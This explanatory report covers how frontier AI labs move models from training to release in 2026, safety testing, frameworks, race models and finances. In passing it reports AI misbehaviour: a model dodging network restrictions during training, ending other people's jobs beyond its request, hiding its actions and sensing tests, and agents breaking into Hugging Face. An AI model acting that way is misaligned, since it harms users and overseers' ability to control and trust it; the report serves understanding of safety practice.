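# Competitive pressure and release decisions at frontier AI labs

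## How a frontier model gets from training to release

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They decide when to start training a new model, when to let their own staff use it and when to sell it, all while rivals prepare models of their own. Competitive pressure is whatever pushes those decisions earlier, mostly the fear of losing customers, investors and researchers to a company that moved first. Testing a model and building safeguards for it have to fit into the same schedule.

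There is no official list of frontier developers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from several Chinese AI companies, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, so membership changes as models improve. As of December 2026, the leaders are three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's lab xAI, also train large models. The Chinese developers nearest the frontier include DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. They often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can undo the release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the gap between American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few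 months, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually at most six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). New versions come out quickly; the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows two earlier versions of Fable, the first from June 2026.

### The stages, and who can stop them

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished in early 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic described its path in unusual detail in the April 2026 system card (the report on tests and risks that accompanies a model). Mythos Preview never reached the last stage, general release, but a successor did.

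Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Mythos Preview was pretrained on data from the public internet, public and private collections, and the output of other models. The company's leadership decides when pretraining starts, and a delay mainly means lost time. Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which he called "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend) and related projects. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on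 the news.

The developer next trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful answers or actions and turns a predictor of text into something that can write software or operate a computer. Misbehaviour often first appears at this stage. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and found that the model had tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut its task in about 0.05% of episodes, and had succeeded in about 0.01%. A developer can halt this stage too, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused certain training for two weeks and some larger RL runs for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter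 controls.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Once a snapshot is good enough, staff start to work with it. This internal deployment usually begins well before the public hears of the model. Anthropic used to allow it as soon as the routine evaluations made during training looked acceptable. Because Mythos Preview had improved so much, the company for the first time kept a model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. Research leadership reviewed the findings and could have kept the block in place, but lifted it, and internal use began on 24 February.

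That check took a day and missed the worst problems. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job on the server, including other people's. Anthropic's explanation is that the short window drew attention to blatant failures, and that its automated tests could not imitate the very long working sessions in which the problems arose. A longer hold might have caught more, but the people developing later models would have had to wait longer to use one that Anthropic found "very valuable".

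In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. It limited the release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave up the income that a general release would have brought, but could still use the model itself.

Anthropic made comparable abilities generally available in June 2026, saying it now had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, had additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. By September this arrangement was common. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes separate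 access tiers for the most cyber-capable versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. General release is the stage at which stopping costs a lab the most revenue. A government is also most likely to intervene at this stage, as the United States did within days of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What the tests look for, and why they take weeks

Pre-deployment testing checks whether a model could help someone do great harm, whether it misbehaves on its own, and whether its safeguards work.

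The most informative tests of weapons risk use human participants. In one trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and gave them 16 working hours over three days. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. The twelve participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The trial measures one obstacle among several, since someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work.

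Cyber tests can run entirely on computers, but they also take time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which specialists had the model attack a widely used browser without hints. The model took 29 hours to build a working attack. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

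Tests for misaligned behaviour give the model a chance to do something it should not. OpenAI built "honeypots" from very hard hacking exercises, in which a model could break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such results are weaker evidence of a model's alignment if it behaves well because it suspects a test, as it may. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested, without necessarily writing this down.

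Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The search found new ones, and OpenAI added countermeasures, which also needed testing.

Much of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. The model keeps changing during training, so a test result from March may not hold for the version that goes on sale in April. For this reason, Anthropic ran its slow human trials on an earlier snapshot and used quick automated tests to argue that the final version was comparable. Finding rare behaviour also requires many transcripts. Clear cases of Mythos Preview concealing its actions appeared in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Outside testers need time too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noted that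 limited time had reduced the depth of its work on GPT-6 Astra.

A serious finding can therefore arrive when the model is nearly ready and most of the money is spent, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that after evaluations over the previous few days, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model is at that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Faster testing would not have resolved the problem, so OpenAI had to either release the model with the question open or wait until it had stronger safeguards and had tested them too.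 It waited, confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model two days later, at first reserving the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

OpenAI's finding was a reason to wait under its safety framework, a document that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such a framework since an international summit in Seoul in 2024. As they describe it, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching level. If it cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until it can.

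Anthropic's CB-1 capability threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. To judge this, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. It had decided in advance that a median of 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, would be a significant sign of CB-1 capability, and the median was 2. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway: automated filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from the filters, procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and security against theft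 of the model. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do more harm than any past catastrophe. The sign of CB-2 capability would have been a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, but none of them gave a 4.

A threshold sets a condition for release, and a company that meets the condition may go ahead. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the safeguards for that threshold were in place. Some restrictions do not come from a framework. Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public did not stem from its framework's requirements, so the tightest limit on the model was voluntary.

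Each company applies the framework it wrote. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as large as a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, one of which clarified that the company can pause development even where the policy does not require it.

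These documents now have some legal backing. The European Union's AI Act lets developers show compliance through a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one that also covers internal deployment. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

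Outsiders learn how a company applied its framework mainly from the system card, which some companies call a model card. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers the release decision, the weapons and cyber tests, the alignment assessment and ordinary performance. A card can include unfavorable findings. In the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But the developer chooses what to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives only a public summary of an internal report on safeguards, leaving out details that might help attackers. OpenAI also corrected or expanded the card several times in the month after publication.

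### Three kinds of delay

News reports use "pause" and "delay" for decisions at any of these stages, and the differences matter a good deal.

If a lab delays training, the more capable model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it, and it cannot speed up the lab's own research. This is the most far-reaching delay and potentially the most expensive, because it pushes back every later step in the schedule. The company can still sell its existing models, as Anthropic has done since November 2026.

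If a company delays internal use, it keeps the trained model away from its tools and data. This protects against a model that damages systems from the inside, but it slows the work of the company's engineers and researchers.

Delaying release keeps the model from customers, and so from criminals who might pose as customers. It doesn't prevent misbehaviour inside the lab, and it doesn't necessarily slow the lab down. Anthropic's staff had been working with Mythos Preview for more than three months before the public could use a model of its class. A delay can even widen a developer's lead if the unreleased model helps to build the next one.

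In August 2026, OpenAI postponed the release of Astra, held back RL runs for future versions, and stopped internal work that did not meet its new security controls.

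## What a lab gains by releasing before its rivals

While OpenAI held Astra back, its rivals could go on selling and improving their own models. A lab that delays a release bears the losses from the delay, while most of the people it protects from a possible accident are outsiders. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard model of such situations called the prisoner's dilemma. In the story, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

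### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two labs have equally good models nearly ready, and each can either test fully or rush. If both test, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it reaches customers first and earns 8, and the other earns 2. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each earns 5. Rushing also brings a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the lab responsible 20 and outsiders 100. On average, that risk costs the lab 1 and outsiders 5.

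| A lab's choice | Its result if the rival tests | Its result if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 5 | 2 |
| Rush | 8 − 1 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Rush, with full liability | 7 − 5 = 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

A lab earns 7 by rushing and 5 by testing if its rival tests, or 4 by rushing and 2 by testing if its rival rushes. Both labs therefore rush and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. Outsiders then face an average loss of 10, which is more than the labs' combined earnings of 8. Both labs can make this choice even if they fully understand the risk.

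The last row shows the payoffs if the law makes a lab pay for everything outsiders lose. Rushing then brings 2 where testing would bring 5, or −1 where testing would bring 2, so testing is better whatever the rival does. Partial liability can also be enough. Without liability, rushing has an advantage of 2 in both columns, so a lab that expected to pay a little over 40% of outsiders' losses would prefer to test.

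A company cannot pay out more than it has. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest accidents, which matter most here.

### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each of n teams has a random capability c, its skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

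A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

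In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at s = µ/(en), or stay at total safety if that formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

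Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
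| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

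Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting further. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so at full enmity (a value of 1) a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Frontier labs are probably closest to this public case, since they can judge roughly how good each other's released models are from benchmarks and system cards. Publishing test results helps outsiders check a lab's safety work, but it also lets rivals see how close they are.

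Liability would be a weaker remedy here than in the invented example. A disaster already leaves the winner with nothing, yet teams risk it because losing the race is also bad for them. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and one kind of accident, while real labs release new AI models every few months and have mostly had accidents they could recover from.

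### Choosing a release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that start work at the same time and choose when to release. Their systems improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm when released. The first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, and both firms prefer to earn income sooner.

In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and time is in arbitrary units. A firm without a rival would release at 2.40, when its model has reached about 91% of the best possible quality. The best date for society, counting the harm, is 2.64. With a rival, both firms release at 0.38, at about 32% of the best quality. If both planned to wait until 2.40, either could release slightly earlier and get 70% of the market instead of half. The other would then plan an even earlier release. This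 stops only when being first with a poor model is worth no more than being second with a good one. Most of the lost time comes from this undercutting, since a firm without a rival would wait nearly as long as is best for society even if it ignored the harm completely.

In Qi's model, charging the firms for the harm they cause moves the release date only from 0.38 to 0.78. Releasing a day earlier adds almost no harm but wins the larger share, so each firm keeps trying to release before the other. A minimum standard for every AI model works better because neither firm can go below it. A compulsory waiting period helps if developers can keep improving the model while they wait, but makes things worse if they can't, because they then declare it finished earlier. Adding firms leads to earlier release.

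These results depend heavily on how much of the market the first firm gets. If its share is 55% instead of 70%, the same equations put the release at about 1.05. The results also assume that better models do less harm, which is doubtful for frontier models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. A model's quality could include testing and safeguards, which also take time, but customers may pay little for them. A firm would then have less reason to wait than Qi's example suggests.

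As evidence, Qi points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks. That fits Qi's model, but labs that use similar chips and methods might finish at similar times without racing. OpenAI's reaction the following month is better evidence of racing. After Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" and moved resources from planned products to speed up the company's response.

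### What could make labs wait

Labs compete again with every new model, so a lab that rushes today may face a rival that rushes next time. In the invented example, suppose both labs keep testing until one of them rushes, and both then rush in every later round. The lab that rushes first gets 7 once and 4 in every later round, whereas each lab gets 5 in every round if both keep testing. A lab therefore gains nothing by rushing first if it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

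Such an arrangement works only if rivals can tell whether a lab has tested properly, and a release date reveals little about that. The lab must also care how rivals will respond later, and a lab that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has no reason to. Anthropic's securities filing suggests that a lab could come to expect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research leading to more capable AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added in the amended version of 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

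Customers could also give labs a commercial reason to test. If a reputation for rushing cost a lab more than 2 in lost sales, both labs in the example would test. Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab can succeed commercially and start a "race to the top" as others copy its standards. The sales evidence for this is thin. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to models that were worse than its rivals' in practical use, along with problems over data retention in Fable. He also mentions how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. Astra had come out late because of its cyber abilities, so customers apparently did not hold a delay of some weeks against a strong model, which is mildly encouraging for a lab that wants to wait.

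Accidents can damage the whole industry as well as the lab responsible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, pressure grew for all labs to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition for an international means of slowing AI, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. In the example, shared damage does not make either lab more careful. Suppose an accident also lowers the other lab's payoff by 20. Rushing still brings a lab 2 more than testing, because a lab cannot reduce its rival's accidents by being careful. But if both rush, each now ends up with 3 instead of 4, so they have more to gain from an agreement. The agreement is also easier to keep, since a lab only has to value the next round half as much as the present one.

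### The stakes in 2026

When rivals are only a few months behind, a lab can lose its lead by delaying a release by a month or two. According to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. A company whose revenue grows by more than $5 billion in a quarter can lose billions if an important model arrives a quarter late, though its older models continue to sell.

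That growth is not secure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Price cuts with new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, possibly because competitors were cutting their own prices. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

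To secure cheaper capacity, Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing to cover these payments from sales. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Anthropic could still survive a slow year, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the listing brought in more. A short release delay would therefore threaten its growth long before its survival.

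Much of Anthropic's income comes from customers who could take their business elsewhere. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning roughly that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. Customers who increase their spending this fast can also move it quickly to a better model. A lab can therefore lose a lot of revenue by falling behind, but the same mobility limits what it gains by being first. OpenAI had the early lead with ChatGPT, but by May 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year, and Fortune (2026) judged that it seemed to have got ahead. In Qi's terms, the first firm's lasting share may be closer to 55% than to 70%.

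Labs compete for investors too. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June, before OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cites analysts who thought the order could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. The IPO price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI's last reported valuation in June was $852 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering broke the $75 billion IPO record SpaceX had set in June. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

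These new shareholders cannot force faster releases by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it harder for the company to raise money. Anthropic told them that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors in the wider market also have an interest in speed. Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly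 40%, and adds that American labs and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

Researchers may leave a lab that falls behind, but also one they consider careless. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. They founded the company to focus on safety, and within six years it had become OpenAI's strongest competitor.

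## The change of stated goal from AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that both sincerely made this promise would have no enmity between them and would take every precaution.

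The promise covers only AGI. From 2024, several labs began to describe their goal as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Where the two words come from

METR, which evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people in those years thought you were a "nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. His group fully expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point".

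The idea of superintelligence dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the word "superintelligence".

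Strictly, AGI refers to the breadth of a system's abilities and superintelligence to how far they exceed human ones. A pocket calculator, as Musser notes, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that definition AGI arrived years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Agüera y Arcas also observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, so the change of goal is partly a change of label.

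### How the goal moved

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence. Both men left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. A month later, Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product". The founders wanted to protect their work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, but they still planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

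Altman's public statements shifted the same way. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, reports that Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". That December, Time reports, he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that a long continuation would lead from there to superintelligence. His clearest announcement came in January 2025, when Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that". By June, Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

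OpenAI's formal mission did not change. In *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary essay from December, Altman wrote that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years, then closed by repeating that its mission is to make AGI benefit everyone.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began using the term "superintelligence" in the summer of 2025. PPC Land reports that he created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge after a $14.8 billion investment deal involving Wang's company, Scale AI. Fortune (2025) gives the new organisation's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (Meta, 2025) presents a choice between superintelligence as a tool for personal empowerment and as a force that replaces large parts of society. He repeated the argument in August 2026, this time warning against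 concentrating AI power among a few, according to *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026).

Microsoft followed in November 2025, just over a week after a revised contract with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wanted AI that far exceeds human performance on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but stays within set limits and always serves people.

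In September 2026, OpenAI returned to the term AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Altman had said on a podcast a few days earlier that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term".

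### Other vocabularies, and the definitions compared

Amodei avoids both terms. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he complained that "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This is closer to superintelligence than to OpenAI's AGI, although the name sounds more modest. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, prefers "transformative AI". His test is whether an employer would hire the AI for a job without knowing it was an AI. AI becomes transformative when it passes this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

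Google DeepMind has kept the term "AGI". In 2023, its researchers proposed dividing AGI into five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person. The next three are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest, superintelligence, is better than everyone. A lab that adopted this scale could therefore aim for superintelligence without changing its stated goal.

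| Who | Term | Definition | Difficulty in applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Which work counts, and whether physical work does |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Which humans to compare it with |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for weeks | A model can meet some parts and fail others |
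| Mann | Transformative AI | AI that employers would hire for half of all jobs, weighted by pay | It needs hiring trials across the economy |
| Suleyman | Humanist superintelligence | AI far beyond human performance, within limits and in people's service | It mixes a level of ability with a promise about design |
| Zuckerberg | Personal superintelligence | AI that helps each user reach their own goals | It sets no level of ability |
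| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | None in the founding statement | Outsiders cannot tell when the company has succeeded |

OpenAI has not been consistent either. VentureBeat (2025) quotes another OpenAI definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and economic value. Fortune (2024) noted that the five-level scale OpenAI adopted that year included neither AGI nor superintelligence; its top level was AI that can do the work of an organisation.

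### When people stop being the yardstick

The definitions of AGI all compare a machine with people. Fletcher and Khan object that "people" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or humanity as a whole. Even with a loose comparison, though, testers can give people and a model the same task. But at the top of Google DeepMind's scale, where models outperform everyone, this method cannot show which of two models is more capable, or by how much.

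Some tests would remain more reliable than others if models became more capable than the people evaluating them. In a cyber test, the attack on the browser either works or fails, however capable the attacker. A weapons test depends more on human judgement, since the graders who counted critical failures in the virus protocols had to know enough biology to recognise them. Tests for misaligned behaviour would be the least reliable, because someone reading a record of a model's actions has to spot the harmful step and may not be able to if they don't understand the plan.

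Deciding what to test for also becomes harder. The essay Keep the Future Human describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats beyond any human or group of humans, and so "by definition unpredictable by us". If that is right, a lab cannot list every dangerous ability in advance. The most capable models of 2026 were not so far beyond human ability. Goertzel told Musser in September that he could do everything Astra did, only more slowly, and experts can check work of that kind if they have the time. His description fits mathematics less well, since Astra had just helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

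### Danger inside the lab

In the practical version of Good's argument, a lab uses each model to help build the next. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called the existing use of AI in research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Zuckerberg wrote a month later that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Fried reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had for the first time given other models a significant role in supervising the training of a new one, Astra.

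A model that does AI research can cause harm long before a release test. For example, it could pass its faults on to its successor if it helps write the training data or grade the answers. Faster research also leaves less time for testing. If a safety test takes four weeks, a lab working at the ordinary pace does four weeks of research in the meantime. Altman imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, the lab would do forty weeks' worth before the test ended, and the results would describe a model far behind its current research.

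Some labs have therefore set capability thresholds for automated AI research. A model crosses such a threshold when it speeds up or replaces the lab's own researchers so much that the lab needs stronger safeguards, even if it never sells the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two. A model reached the lower one if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached the higher one if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months. This last measure uses the lab's own past speed as the baseline instead of human ability.

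Speed is hard to measure because more chips and staff also accelerate research, and because gathering several months of evidence delays any finding by several months. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes a dramatic acceleration or expects one. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Counting expectations gives an earlier warning, but it also makes the threshold depend on the company's own forecast, which a company under pressure could skew in either direction.

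The labs disagree about whether releasing models reduces or increases this danger. In *Reflections*, Altman argued that the safest course is to release AI gradually, so that society can adapt and the lab can learn from what goes wrong. Safe Superintelligence plans no intermediate releases. This avoids the rush to market that Qi modelled, but almost everything dangerous would happen out of sight of customers and outside researchers. Altman's argument is stronger as long as a lab's public models are close to its best internal ones, but it weakens if the lab keeps its most capable models for research.

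### A larger prize for the first

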